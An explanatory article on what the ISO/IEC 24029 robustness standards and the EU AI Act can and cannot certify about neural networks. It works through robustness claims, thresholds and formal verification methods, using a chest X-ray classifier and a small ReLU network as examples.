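# What international robustness standards for neural networks can and cannot certify

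## Background on robustness, standards and certificates

In artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance when conditions change. It is a particular concern for neural networks, the programs behind most modern image recognition, speech recognition and text generation, because a small change in the input can produce a large and unexpected change in the output. The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international documents sets out methods for assessing robustness. The European Union's AI Act requires robustness in the AI systems it classes as high-risk, and an independent body must check some of those systems before the manufacturer may sell them.

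Suppose a medical device uses an image classifier to label chest X-rays as either "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Patients do not always stand straight in front of the detector, so the manufacturer claims that rotating the image by up to 5 degrees in either direction does not change the label. If the device comes with a certificate, what can a hospital conclude from it?

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its network gives a medical image the same label when the image is rotated by up to 5 degrees. The claim does not cover accuracy, because the label could be wrong at every angle. It also does not cover a tilt of 6 degrees, or a tilt of 3 degrees in a blurred image. The manufacturer may have checked 200 images from one hospital's scanner or 20,000 from thirty hospitals, and may have tried eleven angles or found a way to cover all of them. The word "certificate" is also ambiguous,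 since it can mean a mathematical proof about the network or a document about the product.

### What a neural network computes

ISO/IEC (2021), the overview that opens the series, defines a neural network as a set of simple processing elements connected by weighted links. Each element multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its links, adds the results, applies a non-linear function such as a threshold, and passes the outcome on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs for a large set of example images mostly match the labels people gave those images. If the manufacturer then freezes the weights, the network is an ordinary mathematical function, so the same inputs give the same outputs, apart from small rounding differences between types of hardware.

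For the X-ray device, the numbers going in are pixel intensities. A greyscale image 224 pixels on a side consists of 50,176 of them. The network turns these into two scores, one per label, and the device reports the label with the higher score. ISO/IEC (2023) introduces Part 2 of the series with the same picture of a classifier, using cars and aeroplanes, and draws the consequence that matters here. Whether a change to one pixel changes the label is a mathematical statement, either true or false for a given network and a given image. The manufacturer's claim has that form too. For a single X-ray *x*, it reads:

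label(*R*<sub>θ</sub> *x*) = label(*x*) for every angle θ from −5° to 5°

where *R*<sub>θ</sub> *x* is the image after rotation by θ.

A perturbation is a defined change to an input, such as rotation, added noise, a change in brightness or, for a network that reads text, a typing error. An X-ray turned by 5 degrees looks practically the same to a radiologist, but the network receives a different list of numbers. A point at the edge of the 224-pixel image, 112 pixels from the centre, moves by almost 10 pixels, and the software has to recalculate most of the pixel values from their neighbours because the turned image no longer lines up with the pixel grid. The network's arithmetic does not guarantee that the higher score will still be the higher one after the rotation, so someone has to check.

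Testing each image at whole-degree angles gives eleven versions, including the original, but does not show what happens at 2.5 degrees. ISO/IEC accordingly distinguishes between demonstrating that a system maintains its performance and proving it. Statistical analysis is enough to demonstrate it, but proving it requires formal methods, which are mathematical techniques that analyze the whole range of angles at once.

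### Natural change and deliberate attack

Natural perturbations are changes to the input that nobody selects in order to cause an error. A patient who leans to one side causes one, as does a detector worn with age. The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives other examples, including power-line noise in heart recordings, weather in photographs and background noise in speech. Because these changes occur with some frequency, a test on a representative sample can estimate how often they will make the device fail.

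Natural change can also leave each input looking ordinary. One example in the draft is a German speech recogniser whose intended users are half men and half women. If 80% of the actual speakers are men, its performance may differ from what its developers measured, although no individual recording is unusual. The equivalent for the X-ray device would be a hospital with much older patients than those in the test data.

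Testers often imitate natural changes by altering stored data. The draft calls these shifts "synthetic", such as an artificial loss of image clarity. The 5-degree claim probably rests on rotated image files, because rotating a file is much easier than asking thousands of patients to lean by measured amounts. But a patient who leans usually also twists a little, which changes how ribs and organs overlap on the detector. Rotating the original file can't reproduce that change, so a claim about rotated files is only indirect evidence about leaning patients, however well the manufacturer has established it.

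An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network fail. An attacker with access to the network can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the score of the wrong label, and then shift every pixel a little in that direction. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, which the Part 3 draft lists among the ways of measuring adversarial robustness, does this in one step. Projected Gradient Descent, also on the list, takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. The resulting image can look unchanged to a person. In Part 1, ISO/IEC described such errors as built into deep neural networks and hard to fix, and said known countermeasures worked only to a degree.

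The same 3-degree tilt is natural if the patient happened to lean, and adversarial if somebody tried every angle and kept the one that changed the diagnosis. How the input came about determines which evidence is useful. If one in a million of the permitted perturbations flips the label, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen perturbations would miss the problem 99.9% of the time, and a hospital would seldom run into it by accident. The low rate is a much smaller obstacle to an attacker who is searching for that perturbation. A failure rate from random samples therefore supports a claim about natural change but is weak evidence about attack.

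A proof that covers every rotation angle from −5° to 5° holds whether the angle is random or chosen by an adversary. It covers only rotation, though, so an attacker could alter some pixels instead.

### Two meanings of "certificate"

In the mathematics of neural networks, a "certificate" is a guarantee about a function. When researchers call a classifier "certified" on an image, they usually mean that a method has shown that no perturbation from a stated set can change the image's label. The guarantee is that a particular network with particular weights has a given property for a given set of inputs. No institution needs to endorse it, because anyone who has the network, the specification and a reliable checking program can repeat the work. As ISO/IEC notes, a formal method can end in a proof, in a counterexample or without a conclusion, so an attempt to certify a network may fail.

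In commerce and law, a certificate is a document in which a certifying body attests that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Its value depends on the requirements, how the body examined the evidence and whether it was competent to do so. Under the AI Act, the relevant bodies are notified bodies, independent organisations that EU member states designate to assess conformity. ISO and IEC write standards but do not certify products.

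Either kind of certificate can exist without the other. A researcher can prove a property of a network that no certifying body has ever examined, and a certifying body can attest that the X-ray device conforms to a standard from test results and design documents, without any proof. Confusion arises when both are present. The manufacturer might have a sound proof for 200 X-rays, and the hospital might read the certificate as a guarantee for every patient.

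From here on, "robustness proof" means the mathematical guarantee, even where researchers call it a "certificate", and "certificate" means only the document that attests conformity.

### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. They run a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 is responsible for artificial intelligence. SC 42 was created in 2017, according to ISO, and first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, according to the Luxembourg data sheet *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026).

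CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint committee on artificial intelligence is JTC 21. It is smaller than SC 42, with 18 published standards and 35 in development on the same count. Its role also differs. According to CEN and CENELEC's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, its scope includes supporting EU legislation and considering whether to adopt international standards from committees such as SC 42. SC 42 prepared Part 2 of the 24029 series with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement, which governs technical cooperation between ISO and CEN. JTC 21 later adopted the text of Part 1 as a European technical report, CEN and CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023).

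For a manufacturer selling in Europe, it matters which committee a document comes from. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act lists robustness among the subjects for which the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards, which are European standards requested by the Commission to support EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, following it counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers. An ISO/IEC document has no such effect on its own, and using it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

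### Reports, drafts and standards

The three parts of the 24029 series do not have equal standing. Part 1 is a technical report. It offers only background on existing methods and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot sensibly claim to conform to it. CEN and CENELEC likewise state that a technical report they are preparing, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, contains no requirements and will not lead to a presumption of conformity.

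An International Standard can contain requirements, marked with "shall", and recommendations, marked with "should". Someone can check whether an organisation has met the requirements. But Parts 2 and 3 are both methodologies, and the Part 3 draft lets an organisation choose its own threshold, provided it fixes and justifies the number before the assessment.

A text becomes an International Standard in stages, which ISO (2026) describes in its monthly list of work in progress. A committee draft circulates among the experts until they reach consensus. The text then goes to the national member bodies as a draft International Standard, or DIS, and needs the approval of at least 75% of those casting a vote. A final draft then goes to a confirmation vote under the same rule. The wording can change during this process, and the cover of the Part 3 draft carries a warning that nobody may refer to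 it as an International Standard.

| Document | Subject | Type | Date | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of methods | Technical report | March 2021 | 31 pages | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | International Standard | August 2023 | 22 pages (draft) | Published |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft International Standard | December 2025 | 16 pages | Ballot closed April 2026 |

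Part 3 still appears to be a draft. SC 42 agreed to put the project to a ballot in April 2023, and the current text is dated 8 December 2025. The Serbian standards institute's entry for the ISO/IEC draft gives 28 April 2026 as the end of the vote. The ISO/IEC catalogue page lists the document as "under development" at stage 40.60, which means voting has closed, but does not give the result. Part 3 is also missing from the final drafts that ISO circulated in July 2026. The Luxembourg data sheet lists the "24029 series" among published standards, but that description fits only the first two parts.

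Voting on the draft of Part 2 ended on 4 October 2022, according to ISO/IEC (2022), and the standard came out ten months later, on 1 August 2023. If Part 3 took about as long, it would appear around the end of February 2027, provided that the national bodies approved it and asked for no major changes.

All three documents are sold commercially. ISO charges 67 Swiss francs for the 16-page draft of Part 3, and the German publisher DIN Media sells the same ISO/IEC (2026) text from 76.70 euros. The Greek standards body, ELOT, has put the Part 3 draft online for free so that people can comment on it, and retailers offer free previews of the other two parts. The Part 1 preview includes the definitions and the start of the main text, while ANSI's web store preview of Part 2 contains only the contents list, foreword and introduction. A hospital that finds ISO/IEC 24029-2 cited on a certificate would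 therefore have to buy the standard to see which requirements the manufacturer says it has met.

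## How the ISO/IEC documents define a robustness claim

Part 1 defines a robust AI system as one that performs equally well "under any circumstances", which ISO/IEC notes can include hardware failure. No device could satisfy this definition, since no network can diagnose a collapsed lung from an entirely black image, for example. ISO/IEC concedes in the same report that current methods do not assess robustness as a whole. Each method gives a partial indicator, so the evaluator has to combine several. ISO/IEC repeats the definition in the Part 3 draft but immediately adds that "multiple related properties" lie behind it. Manufacturers test or prove these narrower properties.

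### The four parts of a claim

A claim that someone can check has four parts: a domain, a set of perturbations, an expected response and a threshold. ISO/IEC deals with them in separate clauses, but one formula can hold them all:

for every *x* in *D* and every *x′* in *P*(*x*): distance(*f*(*x′*), *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *f* is the network and *D* is the domain, the set of inputs the network is meant to handle. *P*(*x*) contains every changed version of *x* that the claim covers, such as an X-ray rotated by up to 5 degrees. The distance expresses the expected response by determining which differences in the output count, and ε is the largest difference the claim allows. For a classifier, the distance is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ. Setting ε to 0 then gives the manufacturer's claim that rotation never changes the label. If the network outputs a number, such as a dose, ε is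 in the same units.

A statistical claim also needs a limit on the share of perturbed inputs that may break the rule, whereas a proof allows no exceptions. For example, a statistical claim might be that at most 1% of rotated X-rays change label.

A robustness claim can be impossible to check if it leaves something out. In Part 1, ISO/IEC gives the example of a network that must be robust to inputs unlike its training data. A network could fully meet this goal on new inputs from its own domain but fail completely on inputs from another. ISO/IEC's improved version states that the inputs come from the same domain and refers to a list of metrics, but the tester still has to decide how much the inputs may differ from the training data and how far performance may fall.

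The formula compares the network's output for the changed input with its output for the original input, not with the correct answer. This is why ISO/IEC's example of a rotation property begins with an image that the network has already classified correctly.

### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

In Part 2, ISO/IEC describes four robustness properties and notes that others may follow.

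Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. The X-ray claim is a stability claim, and ISO/IEC recommends stability as a property for classification and other decisions. A manufacturer can ask a closed question, such as whether the label stays the same when the image is rotated by up to 5 degrees, or an open one, such as how far the image can be rotated before the label changes. A hospital learns more from the open question, because a label that fails at 5.1 degrees and one that fails at 19 degrees both pass the closed test.

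Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the input changes, and it suits networks that output a number. The non-binding robustness guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump whose doses must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. A pump that delivered the same dose at every glucose level would be perfectly stable but dangerous, so the claim has to allow the output to vary but limit how much.

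A note under the published standard's definition of sensitivity appears to contain an editing error. It describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which is the reverse of the definition. The earlier draft, ISO/IEC (2022), described sensitivity as responding to a change that carries information.

Relevance concerns how a network's inputs rank by their influence on its answer. If a network identifies vehicles, the developer can check whether the most influential pixels lie on, say, the wheels or the background. ISO/IEC recommends this check for tasks that people can also do, because a person can then judge whether a correct answer is based on the right inputs. Experts may disagree, and ISO/IEC suggests that a vote could settle the matter. Two networks can also rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable. The Part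 3 draft adds that each analysis is valid for one input at a time, and that generalizing from it amplifies its interpreters' bias. A relevance claim is therefore much further from a mathematical statement than a stability claim is.

Reachability applies when a network controls something over many steps, so that each output affects the next input. ISO/IEC's example is a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The claim is that an aircraft starting from any position in a given set never collides with another. To check this, the developer needs a model of the environment, including how the other aircraft moves. If the model includes randomness, the result is a probability of collision instead of a yes or no. An error in the environment model can make the result wrong even if the analysis of the network is correct.

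### Local and global claims

A local robustness claim covers the inputs near one specific input. In ISO/IEC's example, a network correctly labels a photograph as a car, and the claim is that it gives the same label to every copy rotated by up to 5 degrees. The result does not extend to any other photograph, so proving the claim for 200 photographs gives 200 separate local results.

AESIA suggests getting round this limitation by making the local tests more extensive. Testing more X-rays gives a better estimate of how often the label will hold for similar patients. But however many X-rays the manufacturer checks, the next patient's will not be a rotated copy of any of them, so none of the guarantees will cover it.

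A global claim covers every input in the domain. According to ISO/IEC, developers can write such claims where each input variable has a meaning of its own, as in collision avoidance. They can list the valid distances and speeds and require, for example, that the network never output a turn command when the other aircraft is distant and moving away. A single pixel has no such meaning, and nobody has a rule that separates lists of 50,176 grey values that are chest X-rays from lists that are not.

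The manufacturer cannot avoid the difficulty by including every possible image in the domain. Suppose it claimed that, for all images with 256 grey levels, changing each pixel by at most one level never changes the label. At most 255 such changes turn any image into any other, so the claim would be true only if the network gave every image the same label, which would make it useless. A global stability claim for a classifier therefore has to leave out the images near the boundary between two labels, or let the network decline to answer there.

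The word "domain" can hide the difference between the two kinds of claim. ISO/IEC requires a stability criterion to hold across a specific domain, not only for a set of examples. In a local claim, that domain may consist of the rotated copies of one image, so a manufacturer can truthfully state that it has proved stability "over a domain" when the proof covers only rotated copies of one patient's X-ray.

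### Inside and outside the intended domain

The ISO/IEC Part 3 draft distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions that are still part of the intended use. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, these include a cheap microphone, people talking in the background and technical terms borrowed from English. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs from outside that domain, such as Austrian German, as well as familiar inputs in unusual proportions. Developers can test the recogniser on Austrian speakers to show users what to expect in Austria, without implying that it was built for use there.

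The domain the manufacturer specifies determines which errors count against the robustness claim. A wrong label on a tilted image of a child counts against the X-ray device's in-domain robustness if the device is for all patients, but falls outside the claim if the device is for adults only.

The draft does not fully separate the two categories. It assigns data with a different distribution to the out-of-distribution category, but also discusses shifts in distribution under the heading of in-domain assessment. However, it requires the organisation to document which category it is assessing, so a hospital can look up both the category and the description of the domain.

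### Why a finite domain is not enough

ISO/IEC calls a domain bounded if it contains a finite number of objects. Its example is the set of colour images with *n* pixels and 8 bits per colour channel, of which there are at most 256<sup>3*n*</sup>. Its example of an unbounded domain is the set of valid English sentences, which is infinite. The 2022 draft of Part 2 already contained both examples and allowed developers to use maximum sentence length as an attribute, meaning a measurable or describable characteristic of the inputs. If a developer fixes both a maximum length and a vocabulary, the number of possible sentences is finite, so the domain is bounded.

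Finiteness excludes very little, because any input that fits in a fixed amount of computer memory belongs to a finite set. A finite set can still be too large to test exhaustively. The X-ray device, for example, accepts 256<sup>50,176</sup> different greyscale images, a number with 120,836 digits. A proof, however, can cover infinitely many cases, such as every angle between −5 and 5 degrees.

A robustness claim can also be harder to write for a smaller domain. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and a limit of 20 words allow about 10<sup>94</sup> word sequences, far fewer than the number of possible X-ray images. Yet a claim about the text is usually harder to write, because a small change can alter the correct answer. Deleting "no" from "no collapsed lung" reverses the diagnosis, while rotating the X-ray by 3 degrees does not change it.

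ISO/IEC notes that a stability criterion requires existing information about the expected output, either from the developer or from another source such as a simulation. When a medical image is rotated, for example, one radiologist's diagnosis gives the right answer at every angle. ISO/IEC also advises against using stability on chaotic systems, except to compare networks, because a tiny change in the input may properly lead to a large change in the output.

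AESIA proposes a test for a classifier of false reports. The tester selects equal numbers of reports labelled true and false, then makes new versions by replacing 5% of the words at random, or ten words in a 200-word report, with words from a broad Spanish list. If one of the replaced words is "not" or the name of a stolen object, the new report may contradict itself, and nobody knows whether the old label still applies. The test can therefore show that the classifier's answer changed, but not whether it should have. AESIA treats this as a test of sensitivity, although the uniform response it asks for is what ISO/IEC calls stability.

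ISO/IEC requires that clearly defined attributes determine the domain, and recommends that the robustness specification bound those attributes. It does not require the domain to be finite. Good attributes exclude inputs for a reason. For a system that captures faces, ISO/IEC's examples include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% of the face in view. A user can check whether a photograph meets conditions like these, but knowing that the domain is finite would not help them tell whether the photograph belongs to it.

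### Who chooses the threshold

The manufacturer chooses the domain, the perturbations and the threshold. Part 2 requires a sensitivity criterion to state the thresholds to be checked but gives no values. The Part 3 draft requires the organisation to base its threshold, which it fixes in advance, on the task, the context and accepted good practice. The system "shall be considered robust along that property" if the measured failure rate is below the threshold. If the network's label changes for 4% of the rotated X-rays, the device counts as robust with a threshold of 5% but not with a threshold of 3%.

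Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents a manufacturer from moving it after seeing the final result, but the manufacturer may still know roughly what that result will be. If an organisation has set no threshold when the project begins, the draft lets it set one during development, taking into account a baseline evaluation of performance. A team that measures a baseline failure rate of 4% could set the threshold at 5% and pass comfortably. It would still have to justify that choice, so how strict the threshold is depends largely on who reads the justification and how critically.

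The manufacturer has similar discretion over the other parts of the claim. If its network fails on images tilted by 4 degrees, it can claim robustness up to 3 degrees. It can also choose a different expected response, because the draft allows organisations to achieve robustness by organisational means, such as handing control to an operator. The assessment may then examine whether the device detects a tilted image and refers it to a radiologist, rather than whether it labels the image correctly. The draft requires tests of "meaningful combinations" of perturbations, such as tilt with blur, but the organisation decides which combinations are meaningful.

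Not setting a single pass mark is reasonable, because a failure rate of 1% might be excellent for an app that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable for a device that looks for collapsed lungs. Narrowing a claim is also legitimate if the buyer can see what it still covers. However, "robust" may then mean different things on two certificates. In Part 2, ISO/IEC requires that networks be compared on the same task, domain and objective, but competing manufacturers have no obligation to choose the same ones.

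### Standards for every sector or for each one

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that this freedom leaves too much to interpretation. They hold that the word "robustness" is useful in practice only once someone has specified "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. They draw on Freiesleben and Grote, who describe robustness as a relation between a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. These correspond closely to the expected response, perturbation, domain and threshold in the formula above.

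The question "of what" matters because the most important measure of performance depends on the use. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept false alarms. A perturbation that makes a system more cautious, so that it approves fewer videos or flags fewer shoppers, might do little damage to the filter but ruin the shop's system.

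Tamponi and colleagues address the question "to what" by comparing two published studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers tested a network for detecting kidney cancer in tissue samples against six types of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on images from the United States as well. Both studies measured how well the network separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the change, but neither test could replace the other. The comparison is weaker evidence of what each use requires, because it reflects what two research teams chose to study, and a hospital might reasonably want both tests for both networks.

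Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. Horizontal standards, which apply to all sectors, would provide shared terms and principles. Standards for each domain would list the relevant perturbations and guide the choice of tests and thresholds, and a regularly updated repository would collect good practice. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission's request to the European standards bodies already allows for specifications by domain and asks for at least a range of technical options.

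According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, favours relying mainly on a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific provisions only when strictly necessary. It also expects the horizontal requirements to be clear enough to apply to particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible, though they accept that horizontal standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. Their own example also provides an argument for horizontal standards. A sector-specific standard for medical imaging would cover both the kidney and tuberculosis classifiers, so it would still have to let the manufacturer choose whether to address attacks or foreign patients, or go into much finer detail.

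*AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes a planned European standard with high-level horizontal requirements and a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. The Part 3 draft, dated less than three weeks after *Lost in Vagueness*, answers some of the criticism by requiring manufacturers to specify the domain, the perturbations and the threshold. An assessor can use a horizontal rule of this kind to identify an incomplete claim. But to decide whether changing the label on 5% of tilted X-rays is acceptable when the condition is a collapsed lung, the assessor also needs a figure from the medical field or the judgement of someone who knows the consequences of a missed case.

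## Proving robustness with formal methods

A manufacturer that has written down a complete claim can try to prove it. ISO/IEC divides the work into three steps. The developer builds a model that captures every possible behaviour of the system, states the requirement mathematically, and uses a formal method to check whether the model meets the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

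The first step is easier for a neural network than for most software, because a network with frozen weights is already a mathematical function. Developers can save it as an ONNX file, a common format that lists the layers and weights, and load it into a verification tool. The file leaves out whatever the device does before the network runs. If the X-ray device sharpens each image first, the developer has to add the sharpening to the model, or the proof will cover only changes that occur after sharpening.

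For the second step, many tools read a format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample instead of the desired behaviour (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For the X-ray claim, the counterexample would be a permitted version of the image that gets the other label. If the tool shows that no input fits the description, it has proved the claim. The original format had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. A stricter version came out in 2026.

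Rotation is harder to express than noise. A tool usually starts from a lowest and a highest value for each input, which suits a claim about noise that changes each pixel by at most two grey levels. The rotated copies of an X-ray do not include every combination of values within such ranges, because a single angle determines every pixel. The developer can work out each pixel's range over all the angles and prove the claim for every combination, including many images that no rotation produces. Alternatively, the developer can add the rotation to the network as an extra layer, which leaves the angle as the only input.

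### A network small enough to check by hand

The three outcomes are easiest to see in a network with two inputs, two processing elements and one score:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*y* = *h*<sub>2</sub> − 2*h*<sub>1</sub>

The function max(0, ·), called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network answers "yes" if *y* is above 0 and "no" otherwise. For the input (0.5, 0.4), *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0.1, *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0.9 and *y* is 0.7, so the answer is "yes". The claim is that the answer stays "yes" if each input changes by at most *e*.

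The simplest way to check this is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity through the network. With *e* = 0.1, *x*<sub>1</sub> lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*<sub>2</sub> between 0.3 and 0.5. Their difference is at most 0.3, so *h*<sub>1</sub> lies between 0 and 0.3. Their sum, and therefore *h*<sub>2</sub>, lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1, so every possible score is above 0, which proves the claim.

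With *e* = 0.15, the same calculation gives a lowest score of 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2. That is below 0, but it is not a counterexample, because no input produces it. *h*<sub>2</sub> is as low as 0.6 only when *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0.35, and *h*<sub>1</sub> is as high as 0.4 only when *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0.65. Interval arithmetic does not account for both elements receiving the same *x*<sub>1</sub>. The score never falls below 0.10, so the claim is true, but the method has failed to prove it.

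With *e* = 0.2, the claim is false. The input (0.7, 0.2) gives *h*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5, *h*<sub>2</sub> = 0.9 and *y* = −0.1, so the answer changes to "no". Interval arithmetic can't find this point because it works only with ranges. Tools therefore run a separate search for counterexamples, often using Projected Gradient Descent, which attackers also use.

| *e* | Range of *y* from interval arithmetic | Exact minimum of *y* | Outcome |
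|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.30 | Proof |
| 0.15 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 0.10 | Inconclusive, though the claim is true |
| 0.20 | −0.5 to 1.3 | −0.10 | Counterexample at (0.7, 0.2) |

The score is lowest when *x*<sub>1</sub> is as high and *x*<sub>2</sub> as low as the claim permits. At that point the score is 0.7 − 4*e*, which reaches 0 at *e* = 0.175, so the claim is true for every *e* below 0.175. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.7 − 6*e*, so it can prove the claim only up to about 0.117. A manufacturer that relied on interval arithmetic alone would have to advertise a third less robustness than its network has.

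### Solvers

A solver treats the network and the counterexample as a system of equations and inequalities and determines whether the system has a solution. For *e* = 0.15, the question is whether any permitted input gives a score of 0 or less. The sum of the inputs is always positive, so *h*<sub>2</sub> simply equals *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>. The other element can be in either of two states:

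- If *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least *x*<sub>2</sub>, the score is 3*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, which is never less than 3 × 0.25 − 0.65 = 0.10.
- If *x*<sub>1</sub> is less than *x*<sub>2</sub>, the score is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is never less than 0.6.

Neither case allows a score of 0 or less, so the solver has proved a claim that defeated interval arithmetic.

Satisfiability solvers organise this case analysis as a problem in logic. When a combination of cases leads to a contradiction, a solver such as NeuralSAT records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail in the same way. Mixed-integer solvers represent each choice by a variable *a* that can only be 0 or 1. For *h*<sub>1</sub> at *e* = 0.15, the constraints are:

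*h*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0, *h*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0.4*a*, *h*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.2(1 − *a*)

Setting *a* to 1 forces *h*<sub>1</sub> to equal the difference between the inputs, and setting it to 0 forces *h*<sub>1</sub> to be 0. The solver then finds that the smallest *y* is 0.10, from which the developer can also see how much margin remains.

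With enough time and exact arithmetic, a solver always reaches the right answer for a network of this kind. But each element that could be in either state can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such elements has up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Good solvers rule out nearly all of them without checking each one, but nobody can guarantee how long that will take for a given network.

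The difficulty also depends on how the developer built the network. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more elements whose state is uncertain, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation avoids the case analysis by replacing the set of possible inputs with a simpler shape that contains them all and following that shape through the layers. If every output in the final shape satisfies the requirement, so does every real output. Interval arithmetic, which uses boxes as the shapes, takes little more time than running the network, but the box can grow at every layer until it is too loose to prove anything.

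Better shapes keep some of the connections between quantities. At *e* = 0.15, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between −0.2 and 0.4, and a straight line drawn above the ReLU function over that range gives:

*h*<sub>1</sub> ≤ ⅔(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.2)

Substituting this limit into the score gives a lower bound written in terms of the inputs themselves, so *x*<sub>1</sub> can no longer have two values at once:

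*y* ≥ −⅓*x*<sub>1</sub> + 7⁄3*x*<sub>2</sub> − 4⁄15

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.65, 0.25), where it equals 0.10, so the method has proved the claim without splitting it into cases. Here the bound matches the exact minimum because the line touches the ReLU function at the worst input. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the functions accumulate.

A developer can also keep the crude boxes and split the input range into pieces. For *x*<sub>1</sub> between 0.35 and 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a score of at least 0.1. From 0.5 to 0.575 it also gives at least 0.1, and from 0.575 to 0.65 at least 0.025. All three bounds are positive, so together they prove the claim that interval arithmetic could not prove over the whole range at once. Branch and bound automates this by splitting only the pieces that remain inconclusive. The most successful current tools combine it with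 straight-line bounds and run thousands of calculations in parallel on graphics processors. In principle this is as exact as a solver, but it can take just as long.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition tool, uses only methods that need little computation. It searches for a counterexample, then tries straight-line bounds, and stops if neither works. In the 2026 competition it settled 1,551 of 3,373 problems, or 46%, although it proved only 544 claims, compared with 1,982 for the winner. Some of the problems came from sets whose easiest cases had been removed, so these methods would probably do better on an ordinary collection of images.

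### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates the set of outputs that a set of inputs can produce. For the small network at *e* = 0.15, the exact output set is every score from 0.10 to 1.10. An exact analysis cuts the set in two whenever it crosses the point where a ReLU element switches state, so the pieces can multiply as a solver's cases do. An approximate analysis encloses the pieces in one larger shape, as abstract interpretation does. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first looks for counterexamples, then tries a loose enclosure, then a tighter one, and starts the exact analysis only if those fail.

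Formal methods are most useful when the network controls something. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put bounds on the networks' outputs, then worked out every way an encounter between two aircraft could develop if the pilots followed the advice. This proved safety both for networks that advise turns and for those that advise climbs and descents, provided the aircraft moved within assumed limits. When Julian relaxed those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe. Each further step adds uncertainty about the aircraft's positions, so the set of possible encounters can grow until the analysis is no longer useful.

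### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The ACAS X family stores its decision logic in a large numerical table, which researchers have tried to replace with much smaller neural networks. The test case consists of 45 of these networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories.

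In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. The runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The properties covered whole ranges of flight conditions, which made them more useful than claims about individual test points, but proving them did not prove that the aircraft would avoid each other.

The ACAS Xu networks, which give advice to aircraft, are now one of the easier benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools that began in 2020. The benchmark has 186 problems, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six others on one network each. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN,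 took between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds on each of the first fourteen problems.

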